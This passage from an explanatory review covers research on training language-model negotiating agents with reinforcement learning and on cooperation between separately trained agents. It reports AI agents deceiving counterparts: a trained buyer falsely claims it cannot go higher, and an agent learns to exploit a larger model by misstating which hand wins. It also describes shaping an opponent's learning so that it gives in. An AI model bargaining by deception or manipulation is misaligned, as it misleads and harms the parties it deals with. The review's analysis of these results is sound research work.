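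Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to negotiate as a buyer. Before each negotiation, the buyer and seller each receive a prompt, or written instructions, with the product's description and list price. The buyer's prompt also includes its budget and the seller's includes its cost, but neither side sees the other's limit.

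On each turn, the model writes private reasoning, a message and a formal action, such as offering $35, accepting the last offer or quitting. The simulator deletes the reasoning before passing the turn to the other side. Only the action is binding, so a program can calculate the result without deciding whether "I could maybe do $40" was an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates talk from offers, with one software command for sending a message and another for making an offer.

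If the two sides agree on a price *P*, a buyer with budget *B* facing a seller with cost *C* receives the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the buyer captures $15 of the $20 surplus, so its reward is 0.75. The reward would be 1 at a price of $30 and 0 at a price of $50.

Now suppose the seller's cost is $60, so no price suits both sides. The simulator doesn't let the seller go below $60, so the formula gives at most (50 − 60)/10 = −1 for a purchase. Rewards cannot fall below −1, so every purchase earns exactly that. The simulator also gives −1 for any offer above the budget and for replies in the wrong format. A buyer that quits or runs out of turns earns 0, so walking away is the right choice, but the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost and has to infer from the seller's behaviour that no deal is possible.

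Both studies train the model with group relative policy optimisation. The model negotiates over the same product several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The algorithm then makes above-average attempts more likely, as Lewis and colleagues' algorithm did. Comparing attempts at the same negotiation keeps rewards that come from an easy opponent or a large surplus from being credited to good bargaining.

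### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu and colleagues used the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, for both sides but trained only the buyer. They divided 930 Amazon products into 802 for training and 128 for testing. In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, for at most six rounds each time. The simulator intercepted any seller reply that broke the rules or went below cost. Otherwise the buyer might have learned to trick the seller into selling at a loss.

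The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

| Iterations | Buyer's opening offers | Effect on negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall quickly from near the budget | The buyer captures more of the surplus |
| 12–20 | Reach a temporary low | The seller keeps walking away, and the deal rate hits its lowest point |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | The deal rate recovers |
| 30–60 | Fall again | The deal rate stays near 90 per cent, and negotiations grow longer |

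During the deadlock in iterations 12 to 20, the average reward levelled off instead of collapsing, because a few very cheap purchases made up for many failed negotiations. A buyer that earns 0.9 in half of its negotiations and nothing in the rest has the same average as one that earns 0.45 every time. A developer who watched only the average reward could therefore miss the deadlock.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn. The trained model offered $10, $25 and then $30, said it could go no higher, and bought the cologne for $30. That claim was false, and training for profit can reward such dishonesty. The seller may have been persuaded by the argument, or it may have given in only because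 the buyer kept making low offers.

The table shows results on the 128 test products, with the untrained Qwen model as the seller.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 91.2% | 37% |
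| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking (671 billion) | 0.32 | 91.8% | 33% |

The trained buyer earned almost twice as much as GPT-5.4 while closing about the same proportion of deals, so nearly all of its extra profit came from the seller's share. Training also cut the rate of offers above budget from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

This comparison favours the trained buyer, which had already negotiated with the same seller about 30,000 times, while the larger models had only their prompts. A fairer test used GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the trained buyer had never negotiated with. The trained buyer's average reward fell to 0.41, still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. It reached a deal in 75 per cent of negotiations, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4.

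The reported figures for this test are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give 0.408 as both the average reward and the buyer's share in completed deals, although a quarter of the negotiations failed and should have counted as zero in the average. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward would be about 0.31, still well above 0.18.

They also instructed the Qwen seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer earned 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 against these sellers, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.38, 0.13 and about zero. The figure for the begging seller has the same inconsistency and may be closer to 0.54. All three were the familiar seller with a few extra sentences in its prompt, so the test shows more about how the buyer resists emotional pressure than about how it handles unfamiliar strategies.

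### How the strongest models bargained

Bergemann and colleagues first studied models without training them. Five leading models from 2025 each played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. A mutually beneficial deal was possible for only 400 of the products.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it captured 77 per cent of the surplus in completed deals and closed 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. As a buyer, it captured 47 per cent and closed 98 per cent. Its opening price as a seller averaged 3.04 times its cost, while the other models asked about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round, the fastest rate of any seller. A seller with a cost of $1.00 that followed these averages would ask $3.04, then about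 $1.92, then $1.41. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

Conceding quickly did not help buyers reach more deals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67 per cent of its remaining room each round, the most of any buyer, and had the lowest share of the surplus (24 per cent) and the lowest deal rate (86 per cent).

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's approach as price discrimination, a form of screening that works best on buyers who do not wait for the price to fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash waited less than most buyers, and o3 took 88 per cent of the surplus when selling to it. When o3 sold to a copy of itself, it took 68 per cent.

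The tournament doesn't prove that high opening prices cause success, because the five models differed in many other ways. All the prompts also recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so the winner may have followed this advice best. Sellers posted the first price, and they took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing.

Some of o3's success as a buyer involved other models' mistakes. When no deal could benefit both sides, sellers facing o3 agreed to sell at a loss in 5 per cent of negotiations. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3.

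### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the negotiations of another model, DeepSeek-R1, with itself. They then used reinforcement learning to train them in negotiations against GPT-4.1, with the role of buyer or seller chosen at random.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals, but it usually reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but returned the share to about its original level. The table shows two of the cases, both with GPT-4.1 as the opponent.

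| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8-billion buyer: deal rate** | 53.5% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| **8-billion buyer: surplus share** | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| **14-billion seller: deal rate** | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| **14-billion seller: surplus share** | 39.4% | At most 68% | 40.2% |

Multiplying an agent's deal rate by its surplus share gives its overall share of the surplus across all negotiations where a deal was possible. Imitation raised the buyer's overall share from 12 to 28 per cent, because the untrained buyer was so weak that training improved both measures. The seller's overall share fell from 38 per cent to at most 34. The seller got better terms when it made a deal, but it missed so many deals that its principal was worse off.

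Bergemann and colleagues attribute the second stage's bias towards closing deals to the reward. An agent received its share of the surplus for a profitable deal, and 0 for either walking away or making a deal at a loss. A seller with a cost of $60 would therefore get the same reward for accepting an offer of $50, which loses $10, as for refusing it. The 8-billion-parameter seller initially made loss-making deals with GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of the negotiations where no good deal existed. Imitation cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, and reinforcement learning returned it to 4 per cent. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a reward of −1 for loss-making deals.

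This flaw does not fully explain the buyer's decline. After reinforcement learning, the buyer captured only 20 per cent of the surplus in completed deals, so even if it had closed every deal at that rate, it would have fallen short of the 28 per cent it had reached through imitation. One possible reason is that profit accounted for at most 1 of the 2.5 available reward points. The rest came from valid commands and consistent offers, which an agent can produce while bargaining badly. Bergemann and colleagues call this a pilot study and suggest penalising losses, using more varied opponents, and training models to respect their limits before training them for profit.

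### Selling to several buyers

A seller with several potential buyers also has to decide whom to spend its time on. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller one item, three potential buyers and seven messages, with at most three per buyer. The buyers had low, medium and high budgets, and the seller did not know which was which. All three buyers opened with offers between 25 and 30 per cent of the list price, which revealed little about their budgets. They were copies of the buyer from the earlier bargaining study and did not learn further.

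The reward was the seller's profit as a fraction of what it would have made at the list price, capped at 1, with −1 for breaking the rules. The trained seller averaged 0.580, compared with 0.123 for the best untrained model, GPT-5.1. It sold the item in 82.8 per cent of markets, and 99.5 per cent of these sales were to the buyer with the highest budget. GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers on average but sold to the one with the highest budget only 38 per cent of the time.

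In one market, the item listed at $34.99 had cost the seller $18.75. The trained seller asked each buyer for the full list price, then sold for $32.50 to the one that kept raising its offer. Its reward was its $13.75 profit divided by the $16.24 it would have made at list price, or about 0.85.

The trained seller's advantage shrank in a test with five buyers, random budgets and unrestricted opening offers. The trained seller earned 0.540 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.400. In this test, the richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64 per cent of the time, which made that buyer easier to find. The buyers were more varied than in training, but all were versions of one model saved at different points in the same training run.

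A seller with several products must also decide which product to sell to which buyer. In *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller offers three similar products to three buyers, each of whom will buy at most one. Selling a cheap item to the first interested buyer may prevent a more valuable sale to the same buyer later. The trained seller earned 0.407, slightly more than the 0.379 of the best untrained model, Kimi K2.6. It sold 65 per cent of its items, while the untrained frontier models sold 71 to 78 per cent.

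The trained seller was better than the other models at matching products to buyers. Liu and colleagues used the buyers' hidden values to calculate which assignment of products to buyers could earn the most. The trained seller offered 84 per cent of these best pairings at some point, compared with at most 65 per cent for the other models. Its reward had no term for matching, so it learned to match well only because good matches were more profitable.

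### Learning the other side's style through self-play

*EpiAgent* (2026) instead has both sides learn. One small model, with 3 billion parameters, plays both buyer and seller. Each side has secret price limits and a secret bargaining style (patient, balanced or urgent). For each move, the model predicts the other side's style and uses that prediction to choose an action.

Training rewards guesses that make the counterpart's next reply more predictable, but the model never learns whether its guess was right. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that reply. Suppose an urgent buyer has a 0.8 probability of raising its offer after a refusal, and a patient one has a 0.2 probability. If the buyer raises its offer, the guess "urgent" scores log 0.8, about −0.22, while "patient" scores log 0.2, about −1.61. Training switches every 10 iterations between improving the guesses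 and improving the actions.

Researchers then paired the fixed agent with five types of opponent. A seller earned a reward of 0 for selling at its minimum acceptable price and 1 for selling at its target price. As a seller, the agent averaged 0.321, compared with 0.204 for a version that had not been trained to guess its opponent's style but guessed anyway. Telling the agent its opponent's true style raised its reward against one opponent from 0.429 to 0.506, so better guesses would have helped.

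When two of these agents bargained with each other, both did better than when both sides used ordinary reinforcement learning without explicit guesses. The buyer's average rose from 0.023 to 0.085 and the seller's from 0.238 to 0.283, so the agent's advantage did not come only at its counterpart's expense. But all the agents used the same underlying model, and the training involved three assigned styles, which are much simpler to guess than an unknown reservation price.

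### Penalising exploitation

A profit reward alone does not stop an agent from developing weaknesses that its practice partners never exploit. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, therefore subtract three penalties from the agent's payoff *u*:

J = u − λ_e e − λ_c c − λ_x x

Here *e* is exploitability, *c* is harmful collusion and *x* is harm outside the agent's own payoff, such as failed negotiations. The λ values set the size of each penalty. Exploitability is the average extra payoff, above a fair benchmark, that a set of hostile scripted opponents can get from the agent. If the benchmark in the $1.00 sale is an even split and two hostile opponents take 70 and 60 cents, exploitability is the average of 20 and 10 cents, or 15 cents.

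With this objective, two small models reduced the scripted opponents' advantage to zero in Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. In negotiation, the method produced the only agent that outscored its opponent on a standard measure of relative advantage. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the opponents in the set, so an opponent with a different strategy might still exploit the agent.

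The paper also points out that in group-based training, a penalty has no effect on learning if every attempt receives the same one. If two attempts earn 0.5 and 0.3 and both receive a penalty of 0.2, their rewards become 0.3 and 0.1, but the difference between them is unchanged. The solution is to measure exploitability separately for each attempt. The paper's text describes this, but its pseudocode subtracts one shared penalty from every attempt, which would cancel out. A developer who wants to use the method should check the released code.

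### What a fixed opponent leaves out

Apart from the self-play agent, all the profit-trained bargainers above learned against opponents that did not adapt. Bergemann and colleagues give three reasons for using a fixed opponent. The same behaviour always earns the same average reward, which makes it easier to work out which moves helped. Two agents that learn together may settle into a useless routine. Finally, GPT-4.1 already bargained well enough to provide useful practice. Liu and colleagues add that a fixed seller lets researchers attribute changes in the negotiation to the buyer's learning.

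These are good reasons for a first experiment, and the results apply fairly directly to an agent that will bargain with existing models that do not adapt to it. They show how well the agent can claim surplus from such opponents, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if the other principal trained its agent too.

The buyer escaped its deadlock by finding out which offers the seller would tolerate, and the seller's tolerance stayed the same while the buyer searched. A seller that was also learning might have given in, rewarding the buyer's extreme offers, or become more stubborn and prolonged the deadlock. The large shares in these studies also cannot all persist when both sides are strong, because a buyer cannot take 84 per cent of the surplus from a seller that keeps 70 per cent of it.

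The multi-buyer experiment comes closest to testing two profit-trained sides from separate training runs. Every market in the main test included a buyer who could afford the list price, so a profitable sale was always possible, but an untrained Qwen seller sold the item in only 35.5 per cent of markets. Training raised this to 82.8 per cent. About one market in six still ended without a sale, even though the buyers could not adapt to the seller's new tactics. Training both sides together would test this more directly. A builder who does so should report the total surplus as well as each side's share, because two agents can each get better at claiming money while making fewer deals.

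## Getting separately trained agents to agree

Firms will seldom train their negotiating agents together. One firm trains an agent to buy, another trains an agent to sell, and the agents may first meet when real money is at stake. Even if both firms want a fair deal, their agents can fail to agree because the firms chose different rules for what counts as fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

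In the B-or-S game, matching on B gives the two players payoffs of (4, 1), matching on S gives (2, 2), and a mismatch gives both nothing. Suppose Player 1's agent is utilitarian and plays B for the larger total, while Player 2's agent is egalitarian and plays S for the higher minimum. They mismatch in every round and get nothing. This can happen even without greed, because if the agents swap rules, each holds out for the outcome its own player likes less, and they still mismatch.

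Researchers have two well-known ways to get learning agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can punish a partner that defects, or it can influence what the partner learns. Neither method was designed for partners that disagree about the terms of cooperation.

### Tit-for-tat in longer games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single move. In most other games it is a long sequence of moves, so an agent cannot simply copy what its partner did last. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

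1. Before deployment, train two sets of policies in self-play. The cooperative policies maximise the players' total reward, and the selfish ones maximise each player's own.
2. During play, follow the cooperative policy. After each move by the partner, estimate how much more the partner gains from it than from the cooperative move, and add the difference to a running debit.
3. When the debit passes a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. Then return to cooperation.

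In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a partner that defects once gains 1 point. It earns 2 points less in each round of mutual defection than in a round of mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment is enough to make defecting unprofitable.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins, a game in which two players move around a grid. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Pairs of selfish agents averaged 2 points each per game, cooperative pairs 68 and tit-for-tat pairs 63. Against a selfish opponent, the cooperative agent scored 58 points less than a selfish agent would have, and the tit-for-tat agent only 16 less. A new selfish agent that trained against a fixed tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate.

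The method assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable, meaning that if two pairs of policies both cooperate, one player's policy from the first pair also cooperates with the other player's policy from the second. In the B-or-S game, "both play B" and "both play S" are each a reasonable way to cooperate, but if one player plays B and the other plays S, they earn nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich recognise that without this assumption, agents must also settle how to split the gains, and they leave that problem open.

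### Shaping what the other side learns

An ordinary learner treats its counterpart as a fixed part of the world. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an algorithm, LOLA, that takes into account how the counterpart is about to learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the counterpart's next learning step. The update is approximately

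θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η are step sizes and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to each agent's parameters. The first added term is ordinary learning. The other combines how much Agent 1 would benefit from a change in Agent 2's policy with how Agent 1 can alter the direction in which Agent 2 learns.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, accounting for how the other player learns can lead to reciprocity. Suppose Player 1 is more likely to cooperate after Player 2 cooperates than after it defects, and the difference in probability is *r*. By cooperating, Player 2 loses one point now but raises the chance that Player 1 cooperates next round by *r*. Player 1's cooperation is worth 3 points to Player 2, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected benefit is 2.7*r*, and Player 2 learns to cooperate if *r* is above about 0.37. Unlike an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent takes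 this effect on Player 2's learning into account when it adjusts *r*.

In the version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, with 81 per cent playing tit-for-tat. A more elaborate learner, which models its opponent as a LOLA agent, did worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did, averaging −1.17 compared with −1.04.

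Standard LOLA needs the counterpart's exact parameters, which a rival firm is unlikely to share. When agents had to infer the parameters from behaviour in a similar coin game, about 60 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour, down from about 80 per cent. LOLA also assumes that its counterpart is an ordinary learner, which is a poor assumption when two LOLA agents want different agreements. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting in return.

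### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested both methods in four environments:

| Environment | Temptation to cheat | Dispute over terms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated B-or-S game | No | Yes |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the bargaining Coin Game, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the largest total but favours one player. Under a rule based on equality as well as the total, the other player can sometimes take a disagreement coin.

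Stastny and colleagues generalised tit-for-tat so that its cooperative policy could maximise any welfare function. They also made punishment harsher by using a policy that minimises the opponent's reward. They trained some agents to be utilitarian and others to be inequity-averse. The inequity-averse agents maximise total reward minus β times the average gap between the players' recent rewards. If we apply this formula to a single round of the B-or-S game, B scores 5 − 3β and S scores 4, so S scores higher when β is above 1/3.

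LOLA has no explicit welfare function. The researchers therefore grouped LOLA agents by the kind of outcome they had reached in training.

To compare environments with different payoffs, they used a normalised score:

score = the largest value, over all welfare functions *w* in use, of (*w*(result) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best) − *w*(failure))

Under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, always playing B and always playing S both score 1, because B is the utilitarian optimum and S is the egalitarian one. A permanent mismatch scores 0. A fair coin that both players can see scores only 0.9, although it gives the Nash solution. The score measures whether agents agree on an outcome that is optimal under at least one of the chosen rules, not how well either principal did.

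In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. LOLA agents in the B-or-S game settled on B in some runs and S in others, so agents from different runs often failed to match. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs ended close to the egalitarian outcome, and grouping them by rule made little difference.

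Tit-for-tat failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In the B-or-S game, a utilitarian Player 1 expects Player 2 to play B. If Player 2 plays S, it earns 0 instead of 1, so its debit goes down. Player 1 therefore never detects cheating and, with no other way to respond, keeps playing B. In the bargaining Coin Game, a player that takes a disagreement coin for the sake of equality gains from it, so a utilitarian agent counts this as cheating and punishes it.

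Stastny and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best in self-play and discarded some runs, including those where utilitarian agents had learned the egalitarian outcome. This makes the comparison between rules cleaner but makes the scores weaker evidence of how reliably ordinary training would produce a cooperative agent.

### Checking for a different rule before punishing

Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set and draws another if it detects that its counterpart is following a different one. It punishes only if it detects cheating. They call such policies norm-adaptive, where a norm consists of a way to behave, a test for violations and a punishment.

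Suppose both agents in the B-or-S game accept both rules, and each chooses B or S with equal probability at the start and after every mismatch. They have an even chance of matching each time, so they mismatch once on average before they agree. About 3 per cent of pairs mismatch five times in a row. Once they match, they keep that choice, which is equally likely to be B or S. With a discount factor of 0.9, they average 2.73 and 1.36 per round, which is 91 per cent of what they would get by tossing a shared coin.

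Agents that lean towards their own favourite option take longer to agree. If Player 1 picks its favourite, B, 80 per cent of the time and Player 2 picks its favourite, S, 80 per cent of the time, they match on only 32 per cent of attempts and fail about twice on average before agreeing.

An agent that accepts only one rule pulls a flexible counterpart towards it. The table gives the average payoffs per round under the same assumptions, with Player 1's first:

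| | Player 2 accepts both rules | Player 2 accepts only S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both rules** | 2.73, 1.36 | 1.82, 1.82 |
| **Player 1 accepts only B** | 3.64, 0.91 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by being inflexible if the other is flexible, but if both are inflexible, they get nothing. These are the incentives of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Norm-adaptive agents avoid many failures, but these incentives leave their makers with a bargaining problem over which rules to accept.

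Stastny and colleagues say that neither player ends up worse off when one accepts additional rules, but this is true only if the other player is inflexible. If Player 2 is already flexible, Player 1's payoff falls from 3.64 to 2.73 when Player 1 becomes flexible too.

The experiments confirmed that flexibility helps agents agree. These are the normalised scores for tit-for-tat agents from separate training runs in the bargaining Coin Game:

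| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairings had very different results, 0.12 and 0.92, probably because the cooperation coin favours one player. If the favoured player is utilitarian and the other player is inequity-averse, the other player takes disagreement coins and the favoured player punishes it. If they swap rules, the other player doesn't try to take disagreement coins, and the favoured player would tolerate it if it did, so there is no conflict.

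### Whether flexible agents must be exploitable

Stastny and colleagues argue that agents must trade off cooperating with many kinds of counterpart against resisting exploitation. Suppose Player 1 follows its part of a utilitarian equilibrium worth 4 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, while Player 2 follows its part of an egalitarian equilibrium worth 2 to each. Player 1 cannot average more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from the egalitarian equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Player 2 cannot average more than 1. To reach a Pareto-optimal result, at least one player must therefore use a policy that a counterpart could exploit.

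Despite the tradeoff, the players can do much better than getting nothing. They could average (2, 1) by matching on B in a third of rounds, matching on S in another third and deliberately mismatching in the rest. Player 2 averages 1 whether it insists on S or accepts B, and Player 1 averages 2 whether it insists on B or accepts S, so neither gains by insisting. However, this wastes a third of the rounds and requires some way to coordinate the pattern.

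The tradeoff can disappear when each agent's rule favours the other principal. Suppose Player 1's agent is egalitarian and starts with S, but switches permanently to B if Player 2 opens with B. A selfish Player 2 would not trigger the switch, because its payoff would fall from 2 points a round to 1. But if Player 2's agent is utilitarian, it opens with B, and the two earn nothing in the first round and (4, 1) in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted average payoffs are 3.6 and 0.9.

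This result exceeds the limit in Stastny and colleagues, who claim that each player can get at most the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria, which would be 2 for Player 1. Their argument supports this limit only when each agent's rule favours its own principal. A builder can therefore let an agent freely accept rules that are better for its principal than the agent's own rule, and be more careful about accepting other rules.

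### Cooperating with less information

An agent can recognise that its counterpart follows a different rule only if it knows how the counterpart values the outcomes. Stastny and colleagues gave their agents this knowledge, and their version of tit-for-tat needs it even after deployment. Without it, a seller whose $1.50 offer is refused cannot tell whether the buyer follows a different rule, is bluffing or has only $1.30 to spend.

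Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, relaxed part of this assumption. Their agent looks only at its own past rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold *T* and otherwise follows a selfish policy:

T = (1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward when only the agent cooperates)

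In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with α = 0.1, *T* is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. If a partner defects once in the first five rounds, the agent's average falls to 2.4 and it stops cooperating until its average recovers.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games where average rewards converge regardless of the starting point. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the full cooperative reward. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection.

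They tested the method in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other's catch. Young fish are worth 1 point, and those that swim across and mature are worth 3. Each agent therefore helps the other by leaving young fish alone. The agents cooperated with one another and quickly stopped cooperating with partners that overfished.

The reward-watching method works less well when rewards depend heavily on luck. In a modified game of Pong, a player that scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Against a selfish opponent, the reward-watching agent did 4.6 points worse than a selfish agent would have, close to the 5.2 points for approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The researchers then replaced the 2-point penalty with a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 points, which has the same average. The reward-watching agent now did 12.2 points worse and tit-for-tat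 3.1 points worse, because tit-for-tat responds to a move's expected effect, whether or not the penalty occurs.

Hidden actions are only part of the problem in bargaining. Peysakhovich and Lerer still train the cooperative policies on both players' rewards, and they again assume that cooperative policies are interchangeable. The agent can tell from a low reward that something went wrong, but not whether its partner cheated, followed another rule or had less to offer than expected.

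### Advantage Alignment and negotiation games

Later work has made opponent shaping cheap enough for larger neural networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace LOLA's calculation of the opponent's next learning step with a simple change to ordinary policy gradient training. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. If A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, Agent 1 learns from

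A₁(*t*) + βγ × [γA₁(*t* − 1) + γ²A₁(*t* − 2) + …] × A₂(*t*)

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If recent play has gone well for Agent 1, training encourages actions that help Agent 2, and if it has gone badly, training discourages them. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and an action costs Agent 1 one point but gives Agent 2 three. If Agent 1's only earlier advantage was +2 in the previous round, the action scores −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86. If it was −2, the action scores −5.86.

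Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents that sums the advantages of all the other agents.

Advantage Alignment was tested on a version of the item-division game in which both players know all the values. The players make simultaneous proposals, and each item is divided in proportion to what they ask for. Suppose there are two items, and each player values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both players demand everything, each gets half of both items, worth 3 in total. If each takes only the item it values more, each gets 5. Ordinary learners demanded everything. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and were not exploited by agents that always demanded everything.

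*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a language model with 7 billion parameters. One of the paper's games, Trust-and-Split, includes private information. In each round, the two players receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each sees only its own. Each of 10 coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take.

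If both always ask for everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points each. If they always give all the coins to the player that values them more, they average 50. The table shows average points per round:

| What training rewarded | With its own kind | Against greedy agents | Greedy agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
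| Own points, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Greedy agents reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins. Agents trained on the total reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated somewhat less with each other but were much harder to exploit.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against fixed opponents. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning, learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand wins. An agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

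Training was not fully reliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, failed. The method also needs both agents' rewards during training, but not afterwards.

These results do not show that agents from different firms would agree. Piche and colleagues paired each Advantage Alignment agent with one from the same training run, so the score of 41.6 comes from self-play. Fair-minded agents also have little to disagree about in this game. Each player gets the winning hand equally often on average, so giving the coins to whoever values them more produces both the largest total and equal long-run shares. The players also see each other's hands after every round, so they can soon catch a liar, whereas a seller may never find out what a buyer could have paid.

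### Shaping as a way to win

Opponent shaping can also help one side impose its preferred agreement. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model to influence another that was still learning. The opponent updated its policy after every 20 rounds, while the shaping agent updated its own only after seeing five of those updates, so it could learn which behaviour had the best effect on the opponent over time. Neither agent could see the other's parameters.

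In Chicken, two ordinary learners settled on one player swerving and the other driving straight. Each was equally likely to win, so they averaged 2.00 points each. The shaping agent forced its opponent to swerve, earning 2.98 points to the opponent's 1.01. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10, far below the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection. The same method helped both sides in Stag Hunt, where the players agree on the best outcome but may not risk trying for it. Their average rose from 1.30 to 3.96.

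The Chicken result is the most relevant to bargaining, because the flexible and inflexible agents in the B-or-S game face the same incentives as players in Chicken. A firm whose agent keeps learning from live negotiations could find that a counterpart has trained it to give in. Freezing the agent's parameters would prevent this attack, but the agent can still adapt within a conversation.

That kind of adaptation may help if both sides can do it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a varied mix of partners, and the agents learned to work out a good response during play. This made them vulnerable to extortion, but when both agents could extort each other, they learned to cooperate. Unlike LOLA, the method does not require an agent to know its partner's learning rule, so it is more practical for rival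 firms. To apply it to normative disagreement, a builder would need to add partners with different welfare functions to the training mix, then test the agent against rules it had not encountered.

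## Using commitments, disclosure and contracts

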